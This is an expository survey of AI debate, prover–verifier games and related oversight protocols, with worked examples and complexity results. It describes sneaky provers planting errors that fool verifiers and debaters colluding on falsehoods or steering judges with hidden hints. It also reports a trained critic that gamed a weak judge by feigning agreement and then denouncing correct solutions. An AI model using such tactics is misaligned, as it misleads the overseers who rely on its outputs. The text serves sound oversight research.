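To know that 75 is the false figure, however, the challenger has to count the primes in each half itself. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2018 theorem depends on an opponent that can work out which part of an argument is flawed, and that this may be much harder than producing the argument. If the challenger could only guess, and the claimant kept its error in one half each time, the challenger would have one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false number.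 An obfuscated argument is one whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

### Lying and refuting a lie

Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues give an example in which two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. The honest debater says it shows a cat, the liar says it shows a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest debater says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every new lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and it gives the honest debater something else to check. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it to the judge.

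If debaters can generally expose lies in this way, a debater that lies will lose to a competent opponent, so Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will be honest at every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that self-play will get close to such an equilibrium and produce models about as capable as those trained with no safety measures.

These further hopes could fail even if the central claim is true. Once both debaters are honest, they get no practice at refuting lies and may forget how. One of them can then go back to lying and win for a while. Training each debater against opponents saved from earlier in training may prevent this, but it isn't guaranteed to. The 2024 prover–verifier game similarly keeps deceptive solutions from earlier rounds. Winning a debate about an answer may also require a more capable model than knowing the answer does. In that case, debate would have a drawback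 similar to the legibility tax.

The central claim is easiest to believe when the judge can check a fact at the end of the debate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether it holds in other cases, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception. A judge's existing beliefs can also make accurate judgment harder. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the true reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects.

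Irving and colleagues expect debate to work well above some threshold of judging ability, but they don't know whether people are above it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise treats a minimum level of judging ability as a condition for debate to be useful. This makes it awkward to choose tasks for testing debate. Ordinary training on human ratings already does well on tasks that are too easy, and training may never get started on tasks that are too hard for current systems.

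Some knowledge may not suit debate at all. Beth Barnes, who had studied debate at OpenAI, gave an example on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data. The rule may be good, but no short chain of reasoning supports it, so the judge would have to go through the data to check it.

### When the truth wins in theory

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the question in a model simple enough to solve. They describe the world as a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is about some quantity that depends on these features and also lies between 0 and 1. The two debaters know everything and give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, with $N$ turns each. The judge knows how likely each possible world was beforehand,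 updates correctly on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate $\hat f$. The payoff to debater 1 is

$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and debater 2 gets the negative of this. If the judge ends at 0.7 and the answers were 0.8 and 0.4, debater 1 gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Each debater therefore does best by predicting what the judge will believe at the end of the debate, which may differ from the truth.

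If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, debate gives the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether four valves in a factory are all closed. They are, but each debater has only three turns. The debater arguing for "yes" can reveal three of the valves, while its opponent uses its turns on irrelevant facts. If the judge initially thought each valve had an independent 10% chance of being closed, the judge's final estimate that all four are closed is 10%. Both debaters can predict this, so both will answer 10% when the correct answer is 100%. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side has to reveal much more than the other.

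A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem, which forces its opponent to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. The exchange about the passport is an example. If the debate had ended just before the reply about expedited passports, the judge would have chosen Alaska. An honest debater runs out of time if there are enough of these problems, or if each fix takes several turns to explain.

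On other questions, the judge keeps switching sides. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of valves are open, and the judge thinks open valves are rare. Each time a debater reveals another open valve, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer, so whoever speaks last can win. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by swapping the order of speaking. If the debaters' payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still go wrong, as in the example with the four closed valves, where the judge ends at 10% whoever speaks last.

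Debate works better when the evidence comes in independent pieces, as it roughly does when someone weighs the pros and cons of buying a car. The judge can then add up the weights of the pieces, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour). Each debater presents its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking makes no difference. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, the evidence for "yes" has weights 3, 2 and 1, and the evidence for "no" has weights 2 and 1. With two turns each, the judge ends at 3 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 2, or a probability of about 88% for "yes". With all the evidence, the judge would end at 3, or about 95%. The two results are close because the debate leaves out only one weak piece of evidence.

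A major limitation of the model is that debaters can only reveal features and can't make broader claims that they are then held to. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to debate's success. The prime-counting debate depends on them. If the debaters could only reveal whether individual numbers were prime, settling the count could take about a thousand turns instead of ten halvings. Broader claims would also make the valve debate work. The honest debater would say that all four valves were closed, its opponent would have to name an open one, and the judge would check it. The model's worst result therefore comes from a rule that a designer can change. Stalling is harder to remove, because the honest debater still needs time to answer each objection.

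Because the debaters are software, they can also be held to their claims in ways that wouldn't work with people. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described saving a copy of a debater partway through a debate and questioning the copy later. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit, and a debater with an inconsistent story is likely to get caught.

Even with binding claims, the challenger may not know where the lie is. Li and colleagues avoid this problem for some questions by restricting the kind of argument the claimant can make. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the claimant lists 66 as correct and supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really are, so at least 17 of the 66 listings are lies. A challenger that doesn't know which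 papers are bad can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 26% chance of finding a lie. With ten independent picks, the chance rises to about 95%.

If the claimant says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, however, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, the challenger wins if it shows that an argument is this sensitive to small errors. They prove that under these rules honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which is stronger than the hope about Nash equilibria in the original game. But the rules exclude arguments that depend on many separate claims all being true. The chance of catching a lie also shrinks each time the debaters break a claim down. If it is one in four at each of three levels, it is only one in 64 overall, so the debate has to run many times.

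### The MNIST experiment

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The experiment thus used the judge's lack of information to stand in for a lack of ability.

Before any debate took place, the researchers trained the judge, a small image-recognition network, on correctly labelled digits, showing it only six randomly chosen non-blank pixels from each image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. The researchers did not train either judge further during the debates, because training on correct labels at that stage would have relied on knowledge that debate is meant to do without.

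One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Each declared its digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge scored higher. The scoring favored the lying debater, because it played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and the image counted as a win for it if it won any of those games.

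| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar free to switch digits | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the improvement came from making the liar commit to a digit. Without this rule, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could change its target during the game. Dropping the rule removed about half the gain with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four, which fits the argument for binding claims.

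Most of the lies that succeeded passed off one digit as another with a similar shape, such as a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to their rules. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

Both debaters chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with a trained model. They tried out 10,000 possible continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely during the search. The experiment is therefore encouraging about how debates between very strong players might turn out, at least when nobody can falsify the evidence, but it didn't test whether self-play would produce such players.

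### Once training is over

The MNIST debaters had to run a new search for every image, but a trained debater should have learned from past debates which answers it can defend. To win regularly, it has to open with an answer that survives its opponent's strongest attack. Irving and colleagues therefore say that once training is over, the debate can stop after the second step, when the model has stated its answer. The model could still simulate a debate to improve a difficult answer, but it wouldn't need a judge.

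Barnes told Filan that debate is mainly a source of feedback for training. Someone reading a single transcript can reasonably side with the winner only if the loser was competent enough to raise all the relevant criticisms. A model trained on many debates has faced such criticism repeatedly, if its opponents were good and the judge was reliable.

Because people judge the debates during training, a debate-trained model takes little human effort to use. But the user may receive only a bare answer, such as "Bali", with no argument to check. The helpful prover in the 2024 prover–verifier game instead writes out a solution that the user can read. Anyone who accepts the bare answer is trusting that training came close enough to an honest equilibrium, and that the model is still honest on questions unlike those it debated.

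## Which party is trained and whom the adversary attacks

Debate and the 2021 prover–verifier game differ in whether the provers oppose each other and in whether the overseer learns. These two choices are independent, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

| | Overseer stays fixed | Overseer learns during the game |
|---|---|---|
| Provers have no opponent | Consultancy; self-proving models | Prover–verifier games |
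| Provers oppose each other | Debate with a fixed judge | Merlin–Arthur classifiers; debate with a trained judge |

A fixed overseer doesn't change in response to the provers, but it may have learned a lot beforehand. The judge in the MNIST experiment had been trained on labelled digits. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, which describes training language models through debate, assumes that developers first align the judge, for example by tuning it to agree with people's judgements on a small set of debates.

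Consultancy and self-proving models are in the same cell, but they protect the user differently. A consultant argues to a person or a model, which it may be able to mislead. In the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, the overseer is a hand-written procedure. Suppose the model has to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It answers 6 and gives the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84 as proof. The procedure checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6, and no argument from the model could make the procedure accept 12.

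Zhang and colleagues note that the two halves of this guarantee differ in strength. Soundness must hold against every prover, while the model's success at convincing the verifier is an average over some range of inputs. If a model can supply a valid proof for 90% of pairs, the procedure rejects the other 10%, including any correct answers among them.

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues train a classifier called Arthur using two provers. Merlin shows Arthur a feature of the input, such as a patch of a picture, to lead him to the correct class, while Morgana picks a feature to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur can also answer "Don't know!".

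Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code. Merlin might show the top left corner of every cat picture and the bottom right corner of every dog picture, and Arthur could classify every picture correctly from corners that contain only sky or grass. Morgana breaks the code by showing him the top left corner of a dog picture. To avoid mistakes, Arthur has to rely on features that distinguish cats from dogs. An earlier design used a separate verifier and two provers for each class, or thirty agents for the ten digits. Wäldchen and colleagues use the same three agents for all classes, so Arthur can reuse what he learns about edges and corners.

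Debate researchers have also trained judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes training both debaters and a calibrated judge, whose confidence matches how often it is right. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a judge and a debater in parallel, both starting from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. The debater read a long passage and argued for each of two answers to a question about it. The judge chose an answer based on the arguments, without seeing the passage. The more strongly the judge preferred one answer, the more reward went to the argument for it, and the other argument lost the same amount. On a random share of the questions, the judge also trained to predict the correct answer, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

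### One model in two opposed roles

The 2024 prover–verifier game only partly fits the table's bottom row. Its helpful and sneaky provers have opposite aims, but the verifier never sees their solutions together. For that reason, Kirchner and colleagues place it closer to consultancy, though they also liken it to a debate in which both sides speak once, at the same time.

One way to settle the matter is to ask whether one prover's success reduces the other's reward. In debate it does, because only one debater can win. In the 2024 game it doesn't, so by this test the game belongs in the top row. The trainer compares each solution with others that the prover wrote in the same role, and the verifier doesn't change while the prover is learning. The helpful prover's reward for its own solutions would therefore be the same even if the sneaky prover wrote gibberish in that batch. The verifier's loss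 does compare the scores of two solutions to the same problem, but the verifier reads each solution alone. The roles influence each other only through the network they share and through the solutions they contribute to the next verifier's training.

The helpful prover therefore has no chance to point out the error in a sneaky solution. The label shows only that the answer is wrong, so the verifier has to find the error itself.

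Opposed provers don't always answer each other in the other designs either. Hammond and Adam-Day count only two rounds in a Merlin–Arthur classifier, so Merlin cannot reply to Morgana. In Radhakrishnan's debates, the judge saw both arguments, but neither side saw the other's. Models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so each argument instead tried to rebut the objections an opponent was likely to raise. Of the designs in the table, only debate as first proposed (bottom left) depends on replies.

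### Who needs the right answers

Training an overseer to be accurate requires known answers. The verifier's loss from 2021, $-\log p_v(y \mid x,z)$, depends on the label $y$, whereas the payoff in debate contains no label.

| Design | What determines the strong models' reward | What the overseer learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Prover–verifier game, 2021 | The verifier's confidence in "yes" | Labels |
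| Prover–verifier game, 2024 | The verifier's score and the label | Labels |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Arthur's answer and the label | Labels |
| Debate, 2018 | The judge's verdict | Nothing, or human verdicts |
| Debate with a trained judge, 2023 | The judge's preference between two answers | Labels |

The entry "human verdicts" refers to a proposal by Irving and colleagues to train a model to predict people's verdicts and let it judge most debates, because they expected that people wouldn't have time to judge them all. This reward predictor can be less capable than the debaters if judging debates is easier than taking part in them. Developers can test the predictor by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

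A reward predictor learns to predict people's verdicts, which may be wrong. If people side with the wrong debater in 60 out of 100 debates of a certain kind, a predictor that matches them perfectly will also favour the wrong debater. Collecting more verdicts will only make a predictor match people more closely. As Irving and colleagues note, supervised learning can remove unsystematic errors, such as careless slips, from its training data because they don't follow a pattern that the model could learn. But the model can learn errors that most people share, because those do follow a pattern.

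Describing both designs in the same terms can obscure this difference. Hammond and Adam-Day treat debate and Merlin–Arthur classifiers as special cases of a generalised prover–verifier game. Their definition requires the deciding verifier to aim for the true label, and they assume that it has labelled examples to learn from. A debate judge in their framework can therefore learn from labelled examples that the judge in the 2018 debate proposal did not have.

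Kirchner and colleagues expect training on many subjects to help legibility carry over to problems without known answers, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this. They also suggest that a verifier without labels could learn from other signals, such as whether a model's answers are consistent.

Radhakrishnan proposed a test of whether a judge's training carries over to new tasks. Researchers would train the judge and the debater on several tasks with reliable answers. They would then freeze the judge and continue training only the debater on a new task. If the judge still reached good verdicts, its training would have taught it something general about evaluating arguments. The researchers would need correct answers on the new task only to measure the result. In the update, Radhakrishnan describes this test as a next step because the project had too few tasks to try it.

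### One blind spot in both games

In a prover–verifier game, the sneaky prover attacks the verifier, whereas in debate, a debater attacks its opponent's argument and the judge decides whether the attack succeeds.

Suppose an overseer checks arithmetic carefully but never checks units, and the problem is to find how far a cyclist travels in 40 minutes at 18 kilometres per hour. The correct answer is 12 kilometres. A wrong solution converts 40 minutes to 0.4 hours, multiplies 18 by 0.4, and gets 7.2 kilometres. The overseer accepts this solution because the multiplication is correct.

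In the 2024 prover–verifier game, the sneaky prover produces solutions with many kinds of error. Most score badly, but solutions with faulty units score above average and earn a reward, so the prover learns to write more of them. By the end of the round, it may mix up minutes and decimal hours in every problem about time.

These solutions then enter the next verifier's training pool, marked as wrong. Suppose the verifier first gives the 7.2 solution a score of 1.5 and a correct solution 1.0. Its loss on that pair is about 0.97. If it learns to give the 7.2 solution −1 and the correct one 1, the loss falls to about 0.13. Training thus pushes the verifier to respond to something about units without anyone diagnosing the problem.

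The label shows only that the final answer is wrong, so the verifier could learn to reject solutions containing the phrase "0.4 hours" and still accept one that turns an hour and a quarter into 1.15 hours. The sneaky prover would then have to find that version of the mistake, and another round of training would have to correct the verifier. A label based on the final answer can also train the verifier to accept faulty reasoning. If a solution says that 40 minutes is 0.4 hours and then that 18 times 0.4 is 12, the two mistakes cancel out and the grader marks it correct.

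In debate, the judge doesn't change. One debater answers 7.2 kilometres and shows its multiplication. The other answers 12 and points out that 0.4 hours is 24 minutes, which the judge can check by multiplying 0.4 by 60. If the judge had just not thought to look at units, the opponent's correction solves the problem for this debate. The judge may overlook units again in a later debate, but a debater that expects its opponent to mention them has little reason to get them wrong.

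Exposure might not be enough, though. Suppose the judge still chooses 7.2 in 60% of such debates after hearing both sides, perhaps because multiplying by a neat decimal looks more professional. Against an opponent who answers 7.2, a debater wins 40% of the time by answering 12 and 50% by also answering 7.2, since the two are then evenly matched. Against an opponent who answers 12, it wins 50% by answering 12 and 60% by answering 7.2. The wrong answer wins more often whatever the opponent does, so self-play will drive both debaters towards it.

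Once both debaters give the wrong answer, neither wins more often than it would if both were honest, but whichever corrected the mistake first would be at a disadvantage. The zero-sum payoff prevents the debaters from gaining by colluding, yet they still end up telling the same falsehood. Someone reading the transcript would see two competent opponents agree that the cyclist travelled 7.2 kilometres.

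If hearing the objection persuaded the judge to choose 12 in 60% of debates instead, the same reasoning would favour the truth. A modest change in the judge can therefore reverse what both debaters learn to say. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies for biased judges, including a majority vote, which helps when each judge is right more often than not. But if three independent judges each choose 7.2 with probability 0.6, the majority chooses it with probability 0.648, so voting makes the shared bias slightly worse.

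The MNIST judge had a blind spot of this kind. Its mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the successful lies in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9, because the lying debater had found the mistakes the judge was most prone to.

Language models can also find such weaknesses through training. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, one model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was valid. The critic was always rewarded for getting the solution rejected, and it learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it first said that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge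 was rejecting many more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with a stronger judge, which was the same model as the debaters.

The proposed solutions still became more accurate. This can happen because the proposer needs only some advantage from being right. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, for example, a correct solution is four times as likely to win. The researchers are cautious about the improvement because they used a single random seed and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. They attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules, under which it spoke last and had no reason to be honest, and they expect other models to behave similarly under the same rules.

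In this experiment, the critic attacked the judge much as a sneaky prover attacks a verifier, but nobody trained the judge to resist. With labels, a new judge could have learned from the rejected correct solutions that harsh language is poor evidence of a mistake. The researchers instead consider changing the rules, such as penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They don't yet know whether such changes would make the design robust or only make its failures subtler.

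### Who commits first

In the theory of prover–verifier games, the verifier commits to a strategy first, and that strategy is chosen to account for the provers' likely response. Suppose the verifier can make only one check per solution, of either the arithmetic or the units, and the sneaky prover can plant one error of either kind. If the verifier commits to checking the arithmetic, the prover plants its errors in the units and the verifier catches none of them. If it commits to picking the check by coin toss, it catches half of the errors whichever kind the prover plants, and no other commitment guarantees more.

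A verifier trained only on the latest prover's solutions could keep alternating between the same checks. It would check units after a round of errors in units, the next prover would return to faulty arithmetic, and the verifier would switch back to checking arithmetic. Keeping solutions from every earlier round in the training pool makes this less likely. Still, the theory requires the verifier to anticipate the next attack, and training on past attacks doesn't achieve that. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate, local equilibrium.

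Even an exact Stackelberg equilibrium might not give a valid proof protocol. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the two no longer correspond when they relax the restrictions in the 2021 proof, and they give a counterexample in which being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a valid protocol. They also distinguish a verifier with a low average error from one that is hard to fool on any input. If one problem in 200 involves converting units, a verifier that ignores units but is otherwise perfect will be right at least 99.5% of the time, even if a prover can fool it on every one of those problems.

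A debate judge also has its way of judging in place before the debaters speak, but it hasn't chosen it by working out how they would exploit it. The debaters respond to each other. The one who answers 12 kilometres doesn't need a policy for every possible trick, because it can wait for its opponent to write 0.4 hours and then object to that. A verifier has no opponent to point out errors when it reads a solution, so it must already have learned to catch whatever the prover has planted. Debate in effect shifts the job of recognising the trick from a weak overseer to a strong opponent, which must find the flaw and explain it in a way that persuades the judge.

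The order is different again in Merlin–Arthur classifiers. *Neural Concept Verifier*, a 2025 paper that builds on them, restates their ideal guarantee with Merlin fixed first and Arthur and Morgana playing optimally against him. The paper defines Merlin's error as the share of inputs on which he fails to convince Arthur of the right class or Morgana forces a wrong one. If this error is close to zero, Merlin's features determine the class for almost all inputs. In the 2021 game, a prover that committed first did best by sending no information, because it was rewarded for a "yes" even when the answer was "no". Merlin is always rewarded for the right answer, so he has no reason to withhold information.

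### Honest debaters with a second aim

The blind spots discussed so far mattered only when they led to a wrong verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what a debater can do while the verdict stays right. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many true arguments would win the debate, so the debater can choose ones that point towards neglect. For instance, if any cracked joint proves the case, it can pick a rusty joint rather than one with a faulty weld.

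Their mathematical example is a search through a list with several marked entries, where the task is to name any one of them. A hidden fact determines whether a quarter or three-quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list. Someone who considers the two possibilities equally likely, and then sees that a randomly chosen marked entry is in the second half, should become 75% confident that most of them are there. Every answer is correct, but the answers also give evidence about the hidden fact, which nobody asked about. A searcher that knows the hidden fact can strengthen this evidence by choosing to search one half more often.

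Holland and colleagues then prove a result for a formal kind of debate in which one debater goes through a computation and reports the probability of each next step. The opponent can challenge a report, and the judge tests it by sampling. Sampling is imprecise, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. The reporting debater can use this tolerance to shift every report slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden fact, which hardly changes its chance of winning. If $\Delta$ is the size of the shift and $T$ the number of steps, the information the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until it levels off.

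The tolerance is narrow, however. Even in the least sensitive case the theorem covers, it protects the debater's chance of winning only for shifts below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps of computation. With a shift twice as large, it reaches 1 in a quarter as many steps. The danger in this formal setting therefore comes from very long debates or loose tolerances. A debate in ordinary language has no such limit on the choice of examples or emphasis, so a person may be open to much more steering, but the theorem doesn't measure how much.

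The result also concerns what a judge could infer from the transcript, which may differ from what the judge comes to believe. Holland and colleagues didn't test it with people or language models. The result shows that a guarantee of correct verdicts doesn't extend to everything else a debate conveys, but it doesn't show that honest debaters will manipulate their judges.

Competition doesn't remove the problem, because the opponent gains nothing by objecting to a hint that has no effect on the verdict. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a steady shift across many reports, even when each report is acceptable by itself. Over 100 reports, the judge can detect a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest shift detectable in a single report. In their analysis, a debater that reports without a shift still wins a true case with probability at least 3/5,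 while one with a detectable shift wins with probability at most 1/150. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only the steady shifts they analysed.

A helpful prover could similarly choose among equally convincing correct solutions for some other purpose, because its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and how convincing the verifier finds the solution. The sneaky prover wouldn't expose this, since it earns reward only for wrong answers.

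### What remains after training

The 2024 prover–verifier game produces three usable models: a helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a verifier. The helpful prover writes solutions for users, and the sneaky prover can supply subtly flawed work for training critics. The verifier can choose among several attempts at a problem. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by giving it equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover and taking the one it scored highest. Verifiers from later rounds picked a correct solution more often. But each verifier was trained against provers from one model family, so its performance with them is weak evidence of how well it would judge solutions from a much stronger model.

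A Merlin–Arthur classifier drops Morgana, one of its three players, once Arthur has learned to resist her. When the classifier is used, Merlin selects a feature and Arthur names the class, so the user gets an answer along with the evidence for it.

Debate training with a fixed judge mainly produces a model that gives answers. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* uses proposal accuracy as the main measure of success because the researchers expect users to receive a proposal without a debate. A debater could also review other work, but only if training had taught it to find real flaws. The critic in those experiments had learned to condemn correct solutions, so its reviews would have been useless. The judge does not get better at checking units during training, and a reward predictor trained on its verdicts has the same weakness.

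When the judge is also trained, debate produces a better judge as well as a debater, and that judge can then judge debates about new questions. With a self-proving model, the user can check every answer using the same procedure that checked the model during training. If the model has learned badly, the procedure will reject many of its answers but will be no easier to fool.

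## What each design can verify in theory

Even if every model played optimally, the overseer in either game could check only some claims. Complexity theory describes which ones by sorting problems into classes according to the time or memory needed to solve them.

The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. Testing whether a number is prime is in P. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a set of talks fits into the available rooms and hours without a conflict is in NP, because a finished schedule is quick to check even though finding one may take a very long search. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however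 long it takes. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns is in PSPACE, because a program can play through every possible game one at a time and reuse the same memory.

Each class contains the one before it. Most researchers believe each is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

### One message or many

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the judge answers a question $q$ alone, the result is $H(q)$, and the judge can settle only problems in P. If one prover sends a single message $x$, the answer is "yes" whenever some message convinces the judge:

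$$\exists x.\; H(q,x)=1$$

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a verifier can check efficiently. For example, a prover can show that a schedule meeting a set of constraints exists by presenting one, but no known short message proves that none exists. Kirchner and colleagues describe their prover–verifier training as closest to learning a proof protocol for NP.

Now add an opponent who replies with $y$. The first debater wins if it has a statement that survives every reply, and the exchange can continue in the same way:

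$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

In the Go example, one debater claims that the first player can force a win, the other denies it, and they play a game. The judge only has to know the rules and count the score. By a textbook result, every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula that alternates between two sides, as the moves do in Go, so perfectly played debates can settle all of them. But the number of statements has to grow with the size of the question. If the designer fixes it at six, debate reaches only the sixth level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE, and most researchers believe that every level is weaker than PSPACE.

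The overseer's gain from NP to PSPACE can't be attributed to the second prover alone, because this comparison also changes the number of messages. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can also reach PSPACE with a single prover if it asks randomly chosen questions over many rounds.

A small example shows how random questions can replace an opponent. Suppose a prover claims that the total of $x+y+xy$ over all four ways of setting $x$ and $y$ to 0 or 1 is 6. The true total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The verifier asks for the subtotal over $y$ as a formula in $x$. The true formula is $3x+1$, which gives 1 at $x=0$ and 4 at $x=1$. The prover needs a formula whose two values add up to 6, so it sends $4x+1$. The verifier then picks $x$ at random from the integers 0 to 999, say 417. The prover's formula gives 1,669, but putting 417 into the original expression and adding the results for $y=0$ and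 $y=1$ gives 1,252, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false linear formula passes this check with probability at most 1/1,000.

The verifier could have added the four numbers itself when there were two variables, but 50 variables have more than a quadrillion combinations. The method still takes only 50 rounds, one for each variable. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger had to know which half of the range held the error. Here, algebra spreads the error over almost every value of $x$, so a random choice will probably find it.

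Hammond and Adam-Day note that without the small chance of being fooled, a verifier can verify only problems in NP, however many questions it asks. A single accepted conversation would then prove the claim, so the prover could write out the whole conversation, including the verifier's random choices, and send it as one message.

Hammond and Adam-Day compare seven protocols by the class of problems each can verify. The last four are their own.

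| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Complexity class | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover–verifier game, 2021 | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP | No |
| Debate, 2018 | 2 | 1 | Any number | PSPACE | No |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA | No |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | 1 | Any number | PSPACE | No |
| The same with two provers | 2 | 1 | Any number | NEXP | No |
| Zero-knowledge version, one prover | 1 | 3 | Any number | PSPACE | Yes |
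| Zero-knowledge version, two provers | 2 | 3 | Any number | NEXP | Yes |

MA is like NP, except that the verifier may use randomness to check the proof and has a limited chance of error. NEXP is believed to be larger than PSPACE and allows proofs of exponential length. The verifier can check these proofs by questioning two provers that share a goal but can't communicate with each other. In a zero-knowledge protocol, the verifier learns only whether the claim is true. The extra verifiers in the last two rows help train the prover to reveal nothing more.

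Debate and the neural interactive proof are listed as able to verify the same class of problems, but under different assumptions. The neural interactive proof, which uses a single prover, is sound against any prover, while debate is sound only if one debater argues for the truth and plays well enough to win.

### When an equilibrium is a valid proof

The table shows what a protocol can verify when the players use the right strategies. Other theorems concern whether the players' rewards lead them to those strategies. Kirchner and colleagues prove that equilibria correspond to complete and sound verification, and Hammond and Adam-Day give a counterexample for the 2021 game. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

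The main step of the 2024 proof starts from an equilibrium in which the verifier makes no mistakes. If the helpful prover gave a wrong answer to some problem, it could raise its reward by giving a right one. If some wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to it. Either way, the players would not have been at an equilibrium.

The prover–verifier theorem assumes that the provers can use any deterministic rule that maps problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. It can if it can be any function, because one such function labels every solution correctly. But then the theorem leaves out the overseer's weakness, which is the reason for using the game.

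Similarly, the 2021 theorem applies only if some deterministic verifier is complete and sound with no errors. Hammond and Adam-Day drop this condition and let the verifier use randomness and make some mistakes, as a limited verifier would. The 2021 verifier minimises its average loss, which is a problem because a valid protocol has to work on every input.

Suppose a verifier can get any two of three inputs right, but never all three, whatever the prover sends. One input is true and comes up 99% of the time. The other two, one true and one false, each come up 0.5% of the time. To minimise its average loss, the verifier always gets the common input right and tosses a coin to decide which rare one to get right. It is right 99.5% of the time, but it rejects the rare true input half the time and accepts the false one half the time. These error probabilities add up to 1, so the protocol isn't valid.

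A valid protocol does exist. The verifier could toss a coin to choose between getting the two rare inputs right and getting the common input and the false one right. It would then accept each true input half the time and never accept the false one. A single run would be right only about half the time, much less often than the first verifier, but the verifier could run the protocol ten times and accept if any run accepts. It would then be right at least 99.9% of the time on every input. Repetition can't fix the first verifier, because its results on the two rare inputs are identical.

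A protocol can also be valid without being an equilibrium. In Hammond and Adam-Day's example, the prover gets a false input accepted with probability 3/8, but could raise this to 5/8 with a different message. The protocol is valid either way, but a prover that settles for 3/8 isn't pursuing its own interest. (The same example is meant to include an equilibrium that isn't valid. As printed, though, it has the prover use a strategy that another one always matches or beats, so the three-input case is a safer illustration.)

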